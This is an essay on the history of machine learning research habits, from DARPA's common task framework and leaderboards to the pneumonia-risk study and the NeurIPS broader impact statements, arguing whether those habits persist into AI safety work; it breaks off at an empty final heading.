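# Research habits formed when machine learning failures were harmless, and how they persist

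## Four research habits and the claim that they outlasted their origins

In machine learning, a program learns a task from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. For most of its history the field was an academic specialty, and when a model failed, the only consequence was usually that its author had no paper to publish. Hospitals, banks and the general public now use such models every day, but some critics think the field has kept its old working habits. The four habits at issue are competing for the top score on shared tests, releasing work openly by default, accepting a steady rate of errors, and saying little about failures. If the critics are right, these habits should appear even in AI safety, the research on keeping AI systems from doing harm, because much of it grew out of machine learning.

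### How a machine learning result comes about

A researcher collects examples of a task, such as photographs labelled with the objects in them, and splits them in two. The model trains on the larger part, which means that a procedure adjusts its internal numbers, called parameters, until its answers fit the labels. The remaining examples, the test set, are used only to score the model, because a model can do well on its training examples by memorising them. *Towards a Science of AI Evaluations* calls this split perhaps the most important rule in the field and says it keeps researchers from fooling themselves.

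A benchmark is a fixed task with a dataset and a scoring rule. A leaderboard is a public ranking of models by their benchmark scores or by users' votes. Researchers look up the best earlier score, try to beat it, and write a paper if they succeed. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) traces this way of working to the common task framework, an arrangement from the 1980s in which the US defence agency DARPA had teams compete on the same task, dataset and metric.

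Redmon and Farhadi (2018) went through the whole sequence in *YOLOv3*, a short, lighthearted paper. They trained a program that draws boxes around the objects in a picture and names them, scored it on a benchmark called COCO, and put the results in a table beside those of its rivals. One metric counts a box as correct if it overlaps the true box by at least half. On that metric, YOLOv3 scored 57.9 and took 51 milliseconds per image, while a rival called RetinaNet scored 57.5 and took 198. RetinaNet stayed well ahead on a stricter metric that rewards tighter boxes. When a reader complained about their graphs, they admitted that everyone was "just here battling over 2-3% mAP" (mAP is the name of the score).

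### The habits, and why they made sense

Competition for the top score led to rule-breaking that became public in 2015. The organisers of the ImageNet challenge, a contest in recognising what photographs show, let each team submit to their test server twice a week, but a team from the Chinese company Baidu used at least 30 accounts to submit at least 200 times over about five and a half months, according to a notice from ImageNet (2015).

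Extra attempts can improve the best score even when the models get no better. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021) explains that if a researcher scores many models on one test set and keeps the best, the winner's test error will understate its true error. Suppose 200 models each have a true error rate of 5%, and the test set holds 10,000 images. Chance alone moves each measured rate by about 0.2 percentage points, and if these variations are independent across models, the best of the 200 will show an error of roughly 4.4%. Near-identical models make mostly the same mistakes, so the real gain is smaller, but the ImageNet organisers still thought it "potentially significant" in a contest with such narrow margins. They declared Baidu's results not comparable with anyone else's and asked the team to stay away for 12 months. The team apologised. The damage was a misleading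 number in a paper, which seems minor compared with the benefit of a system that let strangers compare their work without trusting one another.

Open release needed even less justification. "As always, all the code is online," Redmon and Farhadi wrote in their summary, and gave the address. Readers could run the program to check the results, or build on it. As long as the likely users were people counting zebras in a national park (one of their own examples), there was little harm to weigh against those benefits.

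The habit of accepting errors is easy to miss because it looks like success. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won the ImageNet challenge and set off the boom in deep learning, the training of large many-layered networks. Its five best guesses missed the right label on 15.3% of the images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. Nobody thought 15.3% disqualifying, and rightly so, because when every mistake does the same small amount of harm, total harm is proportional to the error rate, and a lower average error is the right goal. The reasoning fails when a few mistakes do vastly more harm than the rest, because a model can then improve its average while getting worse at the cases that matter. This is the normal situation in a safety-critical system, one whose failure can injure people or damage property or the environment. Navaie (2026) remarks in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and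 Alignment Research* that most AI fields would call 99.9% success excellent, whereas a safety claim has to deal with the other 0.1%.

Researchers often leave failures out of their papers. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, sampled articles that use machine learning to solve partial differential equations, which describe fluid flow and much else in physics. Of 232 abstracts that mentioned good or bad experimental results, 220 mentioned only good ones, 12 mentioned both, and none mentioned only bad ones. A negative result, a finding that a method did not work or made no difference, is awkward to publish because the method may be poor or its author may have set it up badly. *YOLOv3* has a section on failed attempts, but it covers only "the stuff we can remember", and Redmon and Farhadi concede that some of the ideas might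 have worked with more tuning. When failures stayed in the laboratory, the usual harm from leaving them out was that another student wasted a month on the same dead end.

This last habit is not unique to machine learning. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) cites a comparison from psychology in which 96% of ordinary papers reported positive results, compared with 44% of papers that a journal had agreed to publish whatever the outcome. So researchers in a field can come to hide failures even if those failures were never harmless.

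### The claim of persistence

In *Safety culture for AI is important*, David Manheim, a researcher on risk and policy, says that AI took its cultural norms from academia, where few people consider the risks of their work and openness is the norm, and from the start-up world, which wants to "move fast and break things". According to De Saint Laurent and Glăveanu, that motto assumes that a company must accept some damage along the way if it wants to stay ahead.

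Manheim's subject is safety culture, roughly the shared expectation inside an organisation that safety comes first and that people will act on warnings. Cultures, Manheim argues, are hard to change once they have started, and AI presents some extra difficulties:

- People pay attention to risks that they meet daily or that could hurt them personally. Most AI risks are rare, lie in the future, or fall on somebody else.
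- Safety cultures usually grow around routines such as checklists and drills, which suit present dangers better than the ones many people fear from AI.
- The field does not agree on what the risks are.
- AI companies do not put safety ahead of profit, and they do not hire for it. A culture is made of the people in it, so willing managers would not be enough.

Writing new rules may not help much either. *Carefully bootstrapped alignment is organizationally hard* argues that staff learn to ignore safety rules that seem to slow them down for no good reason. A regulator could still impose such rules, but they would not build a safety culture inside the organization.

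Manheim's list is persuasive, but only part of it concerns inheritance. Companies that put profit first, and risks that fall on other people, would lead to careless work even in a field with no history. The persistence claim has three parts: the habits formed while the stakes were low, the stakes then rose, and the habits stayed because researchers inherited them. Any one of these could be false even if the other two were true.

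The first statement is less certain than it sounds. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* presents DARPA's shared tasks as a turn away from grand promises about artificial intelligence and towards concrete problems. That motive for competing on scores has nothing to do with whether errors hurt anyone. Some early systems also did work in which errors mattered. From June 1996, several American banks used a neural network to read cheques, and a misreading could cost someone money. In tests on machine-printed business cheques, its designers had it decline to read 17% of them, and it misread 1%. So at least some researchers treated errors differently when they had financial consequences.

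It is much easier to show that the stakes rose. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) retells the case of a model that helped decide which high-risk patients in the United States should get more care. Its developers used past healthcare costs as a stand-in for how ill each patient was. Black patients spend far less on care for equivalent conditions, so the model systematically underestimated their needs. Predicting costs more accurately would not have fixed this, because the problem was construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. The problem came to light only in deployment, when people outside the team that built the model were using it and its errors could affect them.

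Redmon noticed the change while working in the field. *YOLOv3* ends by asking what people will do with these detectors, and notes that funders of such research include Google, Facebook and the military. The code had been public for years when Redmon announced in February 2020 that he had stopped doing computer vision research, citing military applications and privacy, as Synced's *YOLO Creator Joseph Redmon Stopped CV Research Due to Ethical Concerns* (2020) reported.

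It is hard to show that a research habit was inherited. The evidence would be a practice that people continue in a setting where the original reason no longer holds, and for which they can offer no new reason. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) describes something similar in benchmark design, where later builders reuse choices made for an earlier test and come to treat them as natural.

Navaie looked for old habits in alignment research, the part of AI safety that tries to make capable systems behave acceptably even under the worst conditions. In a pilot of ten papers, none cited an independent check of its central claim (a replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break the result). Four reported worst-case or adversarial tests, all from the two specialties that study such testing. Nine of the ten did discuss their limitations seriously. Navaie coded the papers alone, and ten papers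 support little more than the conclusion that independent checks are uncommon. They are also uncommon for many reasons besides inherited habit, including expense.

### Other explanations for the same behaviour

Competition may produce these habits afresh every year, with history playing little part. Even if every researcher forgot the 1990s, companies would still want the top score because it helps them sell their models. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) notes that a model's rank on leaderboards goes along with its commercial adoption, and that the incentives around scores have grown accordingly. The Boeing 737 MAX is a good reason to take this idea seriously. As Kroll and colleagues recount, business pressure led Boeing to suppress many safety activities around a new subsystem, and the company argued to regulators that the subsystem's performance in a military tanker was enough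 evidence. Fatal accidents followed. Aviation has some of the strictest safety habits of any industry, so habits left over from a careless early period can't explain what Boeing did.

A more favorable explanation is that the habits survive because they still work. Donoho (2023), in *Data Science at the Singularity*, attributes machine learning's rapid progress to shared data, shared code and open competition, and thinks that fields with only two of the three move noticeably more slowly. Moritz Hardt makes a more reluctant case in *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* (Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems). Statisticians advised keeping the test set locked away, but machine learning researchers put it on the internet, which should have ruined their results. Yet when other researchers trained the main ImageNet-era models from scratch on a deliberately different and messier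 set of images, the models ranked in the same order. Rankings carry over from one dataset to another even though accuracy figures do not.

Hardt doubts that this luck will hold for language models, which train on so much of the web that their training data may already include the test material. Also, a ranking that "works" in the sense of being entirely reliable about which of two models is more accurate can still provide no information about the worst thing either model will do.

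One of the four habits, openness, may also have already gone. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* points out that companies now build the leading models in private and do a growing share of safety research themselves. Strauss, Moore and colleagues (2025), in *Real World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, likewise describe companies increasingly keeping their findings internal. Some developers still publish open weights, which are model parameters that anyone can download and run. Others prefer a staged release, which makes a model available step by step, or to some users before others, because of its risks. In both cases, developers now make a deliberate choice about release, which used to be automatic. Openness seems to have given way fairly quickly once secrecy became profitable, which is evidence against the idea that cultures barely change. The shift leaves the other three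 habits untouched, and *Position: Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research* (2026) criticizes the field for still often judging work by its benchmark numbers.

No single kind of evidence is enough to choose between these explanations. Historical records can show when a habit began and what reasons people gave at the time, but they cannot explain why anyone keeps it up today. Counts of published papers measure how common a practice is, not why people follow it. Repeated experiments test reproducibility, which is whether independent researchers can reach the same conclusions from what the original authors shared, and so can show whether a habit does damage. Studying motives requires asking people, as *The Trust Paradox* (2026) did in interviews about how computer scientists use leaderboards, though people do not always know why they do what they do. Reviews of safety benchmarks,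 which aim to measure harmful or unsafe behaviour instead of ability, can show whether the old methods have carried over into the new field.

A system card, in which a developer describes a released model's abilities, tests and risks, is good evidence of what the company chose to disclose. Incident records cover only reported cases in which a deployed AI system caused or contributed to harm, and they probably leave out most near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not. The closest thing to an experiment comes from other industries, some of which changed their habits and left a record of what forced them to. Manheim's example is nuclear power, where safety culture took shape after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. A reader of Manheim's post replied that Chernobyl and Fukushima, both far worse, came afterwards.

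## The historical record: how machine learning came to compete on shared tests

For its first thirty years, artificial intelligence had no agreed way to tell good work from bad. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) explains how the field acquired one, using 45 interviews, the archives of early researchers and a count of some 90,000 publications. By their account, the researchers' main sponsor lost patience with them and required them to compete on shared tests to get funding.

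### Money without tests

The sponsor was DARPA, then called ARPA. Licklider, who directed its first computing programmes, wanted to fund people rather than projects. In 1963 ARPA gave MIT $2.2 million (over $20 million in 2023 money), and for decades afterwards leading researchers at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon received grants of $2 million to $3 million a year with few conditions.

DARPA's managers often could not judge the research they were funding. Koch and Peterson quote a history that DARPA commissioned, which says managers judged by how nervous the speaker seemed and how the other grantees reacted. The grantees kept a "code of silence" so that nobody looked bad in front of the manager. So the habit of saying little about failures is older than the benchmarks, and at this stage it had an obvious motive unrelated to how harmful the failures were.

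AI researchers offered promises instead of results. Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted in 1957 that a program would be world chess champion within ten years. Researchers demonstrated programs that solved puzzles or moved imaginary blocks, assuming the methods would scale up to real problems, but mostly they didn't. Expert systems, which chain together if-then rules supplied by human specialists, took off commercially in the late 1970s. They worked for narrow jobs, such as deciding which types of loan a bank customer qualified for, but broke down on cases no rule covered. By the late 1980s the money was gone. John Makhoul, a speech researcher at the company BBN, recalled that "AI" had become a dirty word.

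Speech recognition had adopted shared tests earlier. In 1969 John Pierce, an executive at Bell Labs, compared the field's appeal to funders with that of schemes for turning water into gasoline. His criticism stopped most funding until 1986.

### The contest of 1987

In 1985 Allen Sears, a DARPA manager with a small budget, proposed making researchers compete for it. Whoever built the most accurate program, as measured on data nobody had seen, would win the grant, and everyone would have to share their methods. Charles Wayne, newly arrived from the National Security Agency, ran the first contest in 1987 with two entrants. Carnegie Mellon entered a speech recogniser that followed hand-written rules, and BBN entered a hidden Markov model, which treats speech as a chain of hidden states and uses recordings to estimate how likely each state is to follow another and to produce a given sound. BBN's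 model won narrowly. The next year Wayne invited five more teams, and the statistical model easily beat the hand-written rules. Makhoul, who helped build it, says linguists had dismissed the approach as "dumb engineering".

This was the common task framework. Raji, Bender and colleagues, in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, and the Linguistic Data Consortium's *Language resources, intelligence, and community* (2018) between them give the procedure:

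1. The sponsor writes a detailed definition of the task and chooses a metric, such as the share of words that a program transcribes correctly.
2. Competitors get training examples with the right answers attached. A neutral agency keeps the test set to itself. For DARPA this was the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).
3. Each team trains a program and submits it.
4. The agency runs every program on the test set and reports the scores.
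5. The teams meet, and each explains its methods to the sponsor and to its rivals as the scores come out.

Openness in this part of the field began as a term of the contract, which required teams to explain their methods. This also made failure hard to hide, because losing teams had to present their systems too. Modern leaderboards usually have no such rule, and a researcher whose model scores badly can choose not to submit it.

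Accounts differ on who deserves credit for shared tests and when they began. Church and Hestness (2019), in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation*, name Wayne, while Raji and colleagues give a leading role to Fred Jelinek of IBM. Campolo (2025), in *State-of-the-Art*, puts the beginnings in the 1970s. They agree that the tests arose because funders distrusted the field and wanted something they could check.

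### Why accuracy displaced other values

Scores suited managers who could not follow the science. Funders no longer had to take an engineer's word for how the work was going, as Orr and Kang (2024) point out in *AI as a Sport*. Researchers could stop arguing over what intelligence is, because a program with a better score counted as better whatever theory lay behind it. They disliked the tests at first, and one compared them to being back in first grade. Campolo recounts that the same people then began testing themselves as often as they could. The linguist Mark Liberman likened the cycle of training and testing to an addictive gambling game.

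Word accuracy ignores what words mean, so a program that drops "not" loses no more than one that drops "the". That simplification is reasonable in a contest but dangerous in a doctor's dictated notes. Anyone who works towards such a score has to treat errors as interchangeable, even if the stakes outside the contest are high. This way of counting errors came with the scoring rule, not from a lack of practical purpose, since DARPA picked its tasks for their military and commercial value.

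Accuracy took about 25 years to displace other ways of judging machine learning methods. Pat Langley, the first editor of the field's first journal, asked authors for theoretical and psychological evaluation as well as test results. Papers often included learning curves, which plot accuracy against the number of training examples, so a method that needed little data could stand out. Theories of the time also included criteria besides accuracy. "Probably approximately correct" learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984, required a method to very likely come close to the right answer in reasonable computing time and from a limited number of examples. Vladimir Vapnik's statistical learning theory described a trade-off between accuracy and simplicity.

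Koch and Peterson think these checks weakened after 2012, when researchers found that larger networks and larger datasets reliably raised scores. In their count, papers on neural networks rise sharply from 2013 while papers on other methods stay flat. Tables with the best score in bold largely replaced the learning curves. Part of their explanation is that if only record scores count, the safest career plan is to make a small change to the method that holds the current record.

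Competition on shared tests hurt explanation most. Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht compared deep learning to alchemy when they accepted an award at a leading conference in 2017. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, replied that preferring methods because they come with a theory is like looking for lost keys under a street light. Kenneth Church, who credits Wayne with restarting the field, complained that year that the literature was becoming "a giant leaderboard". In *Emerging trends* (Church, 2017), he objected that publication had come to depend on numbers and little else.

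### The case for the contests

Church's complaint carries some weight because Church otherwise defends benchmarks. Church and Hestness argue that only a programme built on benchmarks could have got funding in the mid-1980s, at least in America. On this view, the field would not have existed without benchmarks, so a richer kind of science was never possible. Liberman said in a 2011 talk to the American Association for the Advancement of Science that the contests began as insurance against fraud and turned out to be a very good way for engineers to learn from one another. Liberman went further in a 2020 lecture at the University of Pennsylvania, calling most biomedical and psychological research practice 20 to 30 years behind the times.

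An older episode supports them. In the early 1960s Highleyman and Kamentsky, two researchers at Bell Labs, had 50 people write out the alphabet and the ten digits, put the 1,800 characters on punch cards, and used them to test other laboratories' methods. Orr and Kang report that one method, which had scored 78.4% for its inventors, scored 19.6% on the shared characters. Nobody would have known about this drop without common data. Bledsoe, one of the method's inventors, later trained it on 40 of the writers and tested it on the other ten, which was probably the first time anyone split a dataset this way.

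It is harder to say how much of the later progress the contests caused. A summary in the magazine of AAAI, the main American society for AI, credits DARPA's method with helping to produce modern speech technology, but also lists steady multiyear funding, growing datasets and much faster computers. Even so, the defence is convincing for the 1980s. Koch and Peterson, who dislike much of what followed, accept that the field made its most dramatic progress after it gave up control of its own evaluation, and largely because it did.

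The defence is narrower than it seems, though. Sears and Wayne built a test to stop researchers from fooling their sponsor, and it does that well, but nobody designed the contests to test whether a program is safe to use.

### From handwritten digits to ImageNet

Speech researchers' way of working spread quickly. In 1987 David Aha, then a doctoral student in California, began offering datasets for download so that others could compare results on the same tasks. Conferences started running contests without DARPA's help, and companies began sponsoring them. According to Koch and Peterson, a record score eventually became necessary, though not sufficient, for acceptance at the major conferences.

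MNIST, a set of 70,000 small images of handwritten digits, was made from images NIST had collected from two groups, Census Bureau employees for training and high school students for testing. A program trained and tested on the original split therefore had to read digits by writers unlike the ones it had learned from. *Datasets*, a chapter in a textbook on fairness in machine learning, describes how MNIST's creators shuffled the two groups together and split them again. This made comparisons between methods cleaner, but it removed the part of the test that most resembled real use, where users are seldom the people in the training data.

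LeCun kept an informal leaderboard on a personal website. In February 1999 its only column of results showed the percentage of test digits that each method got wrong, from 12.0 for a simple linear classifier down to 0.7 for a combination of neural networks.

The ImageNet challenge, which ran yearly from 2010 to 2017, used a thousand categories of photograph, 118 of which were dog breeds. The breeds gave vision researchers practice at telling many similar things apart. Someone choosing categories by how much harm a mistake could do would have chosen different ones. AlexNet's victory in 2012 settled the argument about methods much as BBN's had in 1987. Its design was close to that of a network LeCun had built in 1989, but it had 60 million parameters, compared with about 10,000 in the older network.

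### Whether early failures were harmless

Inside a contest, a failure cost points. Some of the programs and datasets had a life outside, however, and there the premise looks weaker.

In the years when AI supposedly hurt nobody, expert systems were giving advice on loans, and investors were putting large sums into systems for medical diagnosis. One of these told a man that he had a disease of the female reproductive system, because nobody had entered a rule that men can't have one. Koch and Peterson call the story humorous. People could laugh at this misdiagnosis because it was too absurd for a doctor to act on, but a plausible error from the same system would have been worse.

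The clearest case of machine learning in early commercial use is the cheque reader that American banks ran from 1996. LeCun and colleagues described it in the same 1998 paper that introduced the MNIST set of handwritten digits to a wide audience. The same group was therefore working to two standards at once, since the cheque reader could decline to answer, while the MNIST leaderboard counted wrong digits. Other researchers could download the digits but had no such access to the banks' operations, and the leaderboard's standard was the one that spread.

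Some harm came from data rather than models. TIMIT, the speech dataset that grew out of DARPA's programme, contains 630 speakers reading ten sentences each. Its makers also recorded a few people with foreign accents or with speech or hearing abnormalities, but left them off the published disc. A recogniser could get the highest score without processing such a voice. According to *Datasets*, early speech recognisers had marked racial and demographic biases, and commercial ones still perform unequally across racial groups.

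The Netflix Prize, which offered $1 million from 2006 for better film recommendations, harmed customers' privacy, although the model it produced was harmless. Netflix released about 100 million ratings with the customers' names removed. Narayanan and Shmatikov then identified some of the customers by matching their ratings with public reviews on another site. Class action lawsuits and a federal inquiry followed, and Netflix cancelled a second contest. Netflix never used the winning entry, which combined 104 algorithms, because the gain in accuracy did not justify the engineering work.

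Interviews are a poor way to find more such cases. Many of the leading figures from before 1986 are dead, so Koch and Peterson interviewed people who had earned doctorates in those figures' groups. For the next period, they interviewed officials who had introduced the tests and engineers whose methods had won, all of whom have good reason to remember the tests as having rescued the field. The interviews were also about how the field judged progress, so a bank customer wrongly refused a loan in 1985 would not have come up. The lack of any mention is weak evidence that there were no such customers.

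### The pneumonia study

Medicine provides a better test because researchers there published a paper at the time and also recalled the work later. In the mid-1990s, researchers on a large American project studied whether machine learning could cut the cost of treating pneumonia. A model would estimate each patient's risk of death so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home.

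Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997), in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, compared eight models on the records of 14,199 patients from 78 hospitals, about 11% of whom had died. As in an ordinary benchmark study, they trained on 9,847 patients and tested on the other 4,352. But they judged each model by how many of the patients it predicted would survive had in fact died, rather than by overall accuracy, because a hospital might wrongly send those patients home. For their rule-learning method, they also counted a missed death as up to 80 times as bad as a false alarm.

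On this measure the models were nearly tied. Of the 30% of patients that each model rated safest, fewer than 1.5% had died. Across the range that Cooper and colleagues examined, the models' error rates differed by at most one percentage point. They calculated that distinguishing logistic regression, the standard statistical method, from the other models would take about 450,000 patients on average.

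*Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, a 2015 paper by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, reports that neural networks were the most accurate models in the project. It gives the results as AUC, the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. On one dataset the neural network reached 0.86 and logistic regression 0.77, but on the 14,199 patients the gap was only about 0.02. Despite the neural networks' higher accuracy, the project team decided not to use them on patients.

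The reason was a rule from a different model. The rule-learning method was less accurate, but people could read its output, and one night it produced the rule that a history of asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. Caruana recalls in AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* that the researchers took the rule to the doctors at the next project meeting. The doctors considered asthma a serious danger in pneumonia, but they also thought the pattern was probably real.

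Both things were true because doctors knew that asthmatics were at high risk and often sent them straight to intensive care. The treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. In slides from a later talk, Caruana (2017) adds that asthmatics also tend to seek help sooner. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20% of asthmatics would die at home and 5% die in intensive care. If nearly all of them get intensive care, the records show a death rate near 5%, well below the average of 11%. A model trained only on these records learns to predict that asthmatics are at low risk. If a hospital acts on that prediction and sends them home, they lose the intensive care that kept their death rate low.

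A held-out test set can't catch this error. The test patients came from the same hospitals and had received the same care as the training patients, so a model that used the asthma rule would score better than one that didn't. Cooper and colleagues had stated the assumption that failed, which was that a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. They made it because they had no records of patients treated at home, and a trial that sent people home at random would have been unethical. They also wrote that high accuracy was probably necessary for a useful tool but not sufficient, and suggested a trial in which some doctors would have the tool and others would not.

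The project could have fixed how the neural network handled asthma by retraining it without that variable. Caruana and colleagues say the project rejected the network because nobody could tell what else it had learned. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received extra care and so looked low-risk. The logistic regression model had learned the asthma pattern too, but as a single visible number that anyone could change.

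Machine learning researchers who had just run a contest between eight models stopped choosing by score once the next step was a trial on patients. They also changed the metric and weighted the errors. This helps support the claim that low stakes formed these habits. If the same people can change their standards when patients are involved, the habits depend at least partly on the setting and should weaken as models are put into use.

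There are reasons for caution, however. The decision gave up very little accuracy on the larger dataset, and it owed a good deal to luck, since the team happened to be running a readable model on the same data and had doctors to ask. When Caruana and colleagues went back to the 14,199 patients with a newer readable method, they found that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk of death, possibly for the same reason as asthma. The original project had missed both. Cooper (2005), in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*, still called for the highest possible predictive performance.

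The 1997 paper lists asthma among its variables but does not mention the rule. Perhaps the rule surfaced too late, or in the project's other dataset. Much of the detail comes from Caruana, who co-wrote both papers and told the story in 2015 to introduce a new kind of readable model. The part about the neural networks is an inference. Caruana and colleagues write that if the rule learner had found the pattern, the networks had certainly found it too, but the networks were black boxes, so nobody could check.

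## Studies of published papers: what researchers say about harm and use

Published papers can leave out what mattered most to a project, as the pneumonia study shows. But there are tens of thousands of them, and unlike interviews, they were written at the time of the research. Several groups have studied them by content analysis, in which readers called coders sort passages into categories using written rules. Most of the papers studied come from ICML and NeurIPS, two leading machine learning conferences.

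### Experiments without a use

In *Machine Learning that Matters*, Wagstaff (2012) examined 152 papers from ICML 2011, 148 of which reported experiments. Of those 148, 55 used data from the UCI archive, a collection of datasets that David Aha started in 1987, and 34 used only UCI data, artificial data or both. Only one of the 148 explained what its results meant for the field the data came from.

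Wagstaff illustrates what is missing with two widely used UCI tasks, telling iris species apart and telling edible mushrooms from poisonous ones. Botanists might be content with 80% accuracy on irises, but anyone planning to eat a mushroom would want 99% or more. Papers reported both results on the same scale and often averaged them. According to Wagstaff, reviewers did not ask which errors were common or whether a gain of a few points would matter to anyone. Jaime Carbonell, then editor of the journal *Machine Learning*, had made the same complaint in 1992, writing that researchers used the UCI data "without regard to performance on a larger external task".

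This was a short position paper, and the count is rough. Wagstaff does not define "interpreting" a result or mention a second coder, and one of the printed percentages is wrong (148 of 152 is 97%, not 93%). A more generous reader might have found five or ten papers that interpreted their results, but that would hardly change the overall finding.

Wagstaff worried that machine learning did too little in the world, and treated risk mainly as something that makes hospitals and spacecraft engineers slow to adopt it. This view, from a critic writing in 2012, gives some support to the idea that most research failures were still harmless.

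### A hundred influential papers

For *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2021), Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues chose the 100 most cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019, reasoning that such papers reflect what the field admires and serve as models for newcomers. Six researchers read the abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion of each paper, more than 3,500 sentences in all. They marked every quality that a sentence presented as desirable, adding new categories as they found them. They also graded how well each paper connected its work to a need in society and how far it discussed possible harm.

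Pairs of coders read 40% of the papers independently. They agreed on the values in each sentence 87% of the time. That figure is inflated because most values are absent from most sentences, so two coders can agree by marking nothing. Kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was a moderate 0.45 for the values in a paper. It was higher for the simpler judgements, at 0.60 for the link to society and 0.79 for the discussion of harm.

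Performance appeared most often, in 96% of the 100 papers. Generalisation, meaning good results on new data or new tasks, appeared in 89%, efficiency in 84% and novelty in 77%. No paper mentioned autonomy, justice or respect for persons. Sixty-eight papers mentioned no societal need, and only four argued rigorously that their work was connected to one. One paper mentioned that its work could do harm, one discussed the possibility, and the other 98 did neither.

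The moderate kappa matters little for these results. Coders might disagree about whether a sentence praises simplicity or efficiency, but they are unlikely to have missed a discussion of harm in 98 papers. Some of the papers that didn't discuss harm were about swapping faces in video or identifying people in pictures, where the possible abuses are easy to see.

Birhane and colleagues also found that the papers measured performance as average correctness, weighting every example equally, and never discussed that choice. DARPA's speech contests had counted errors in the same way thirty years earlier. This is good evidence that the practice lasted but weaker evidence about why, since researchers who had thought hard about the weighting would report their results in the same way as those who had copied it.

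They also conclude, more broadly, that the field's values concentrate power in large companies and elite universities. They point out that the share of papers with a company-affiliated author rose from 24% to 55% between the two periods. This conclusion depends much more on interpretation than the counts do, and a reader can accept the counts without accepting the conclusion.

### NeurIPS asks about harm

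In early 2020 NeurIPS announced that every submission must include a section on the work's broader impact, good and bad. The rule was not made for research purposes, but it created a natural experiment that researchers can learn from. If authors had been silent about harm because they had nothing to say, they should have written little under the new rule.

*AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 papers accepted at NeurIPS. The mean length was 169 words and the median 138. The shortest read "Not applicable", and the longest, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on its language model GPT-3. NeurIPS had shown authors a sample statement of 191 words, so many may have written about as much as they thought the conference expected.

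Authors of very theoretical work could write that the section did not apply. Ashurst and colleagues assumed that anything over 60 words was a real attempt and read the 361 shorter statements themselves. They counted 185 papers, or 10%, as opting out. Of 74 ambiguous cases they put 45 in that group, so stricter or looser judgement would move the figure between about 7% and 11%. The differences between subjects are far too large for this to explain:

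| Primary subject | Opted out | Mean length in words |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | 25% | 117 |
| Optimisation | 24% | 118 |
| Applications | 2% | 203 |
| Social aspects of machine learning | 1% | 211 |

Even in theory, three-quarters of the papers attempted an answer that the rules let them skip.

The content of the statements was less impressive. They often mentioned privacy, fairness, robustness and safety. The average statement used words akin to "positive" 4.6 times and words akin to "negative" 3.6 times. Priyanka Nanayakkara, Jessica Hullman and Nicholas Diakopoulos closely read a sample of 300 statements to see how specific and certain they were, which areas of life they mentioned, and what remedies they proposed. A later review cites their work as finding that researchers often stressed benefits and avoided critical discussion of risks, and that those doing theoretical work struggled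 to foresee distant consequences.

Incentives probably explain much of this. Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021) explain in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* that authors wrote the broader impact statement after finishing the research, when it was too late to change course, and that NeurIPS would not reject a paper for the statement alone. Reviewers could flag a paper for ethical concerns, but only 13 of more than 9,000 submissions reached the ethics advisers. NeurIPS rejected four of them and accepted seven on condition that the authors revise the statement or remove problematic datasets.

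Prunkl and colleagues describe a similar trial in nanoscience, in which a British funder asked grant applicants to list the risks of their work. Most wrote about minor matters such as laboratory safety, and none addressed future effects on society. Some later said they had felt "out of their depth". Nanoscience has no history of leaderboards, so superficial answers to such questions are not good evidence of habits peculiar to machine learning.

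In 2021 NeurIPS replaced the compulsory section with a checklist, which also covers reproducibility. The conference's chairs said that authors wanted more guidance and flexibility. On one item, authors report whether they discussed potential negative impacts on society, but they may answer no. Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2022), in *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*, searched that year's papers for phrases such as "societal impact" and found a discussion in 768, or 32.9%. To test the search, they read a dozen of the other 1,566 papers and found no discussion it had missed.

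The fall from about 90% to 33% in one year suggests that most authors wrote about harm because NeurIPS required it. But NeurIPS changed several things at once, and the new guidance covered only negative effects, which may have discouraged authors who had been happy to describe benefits. The 33% is also far higher than the 2% that Birhane and colleagues found in papers from before the rule. The samples differ, since one covers a whole conference and the other only the most cited papers, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that the requirement had some lasting effect.

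Liu and colleagues then coded a random 231 of these statements. Authors blamed malicious users in 14% and warned against improper use in 18%. They proposed ways to reduce the harm in 11%, and had acted to reduce it in 2% (five papers). Many passed responsibility to practitioners, their whole subfield or future work, and they usually gave practitioners only a general instruction to take care.

Other conferences have since adopted similar rules, including ICML, which modelled its guidelines on the NeurIPS checklist and later began requiring an impact statement. *A suggestion on how to improve the broader impacts statement requirement* (2024) recounts that ICML gave authors with little to add a ready-made sentence saying that the work has many potential consequences, "none which we feel must be specifically highlighted here". *Tool-Genesis* (2026), a preprint about AI agents that build their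 own tools, still has the instructions to authors, including that sentence, where its impact statement should be. *Bet Imaginatively, not Historically in Independent-Data Sequential Testing* (2026), a paper on statistical testing, answers the NeurIPS question with "No" and explains that it mentions only benefits. Two papers cannot show how common such omissions are.

### Counts made by software

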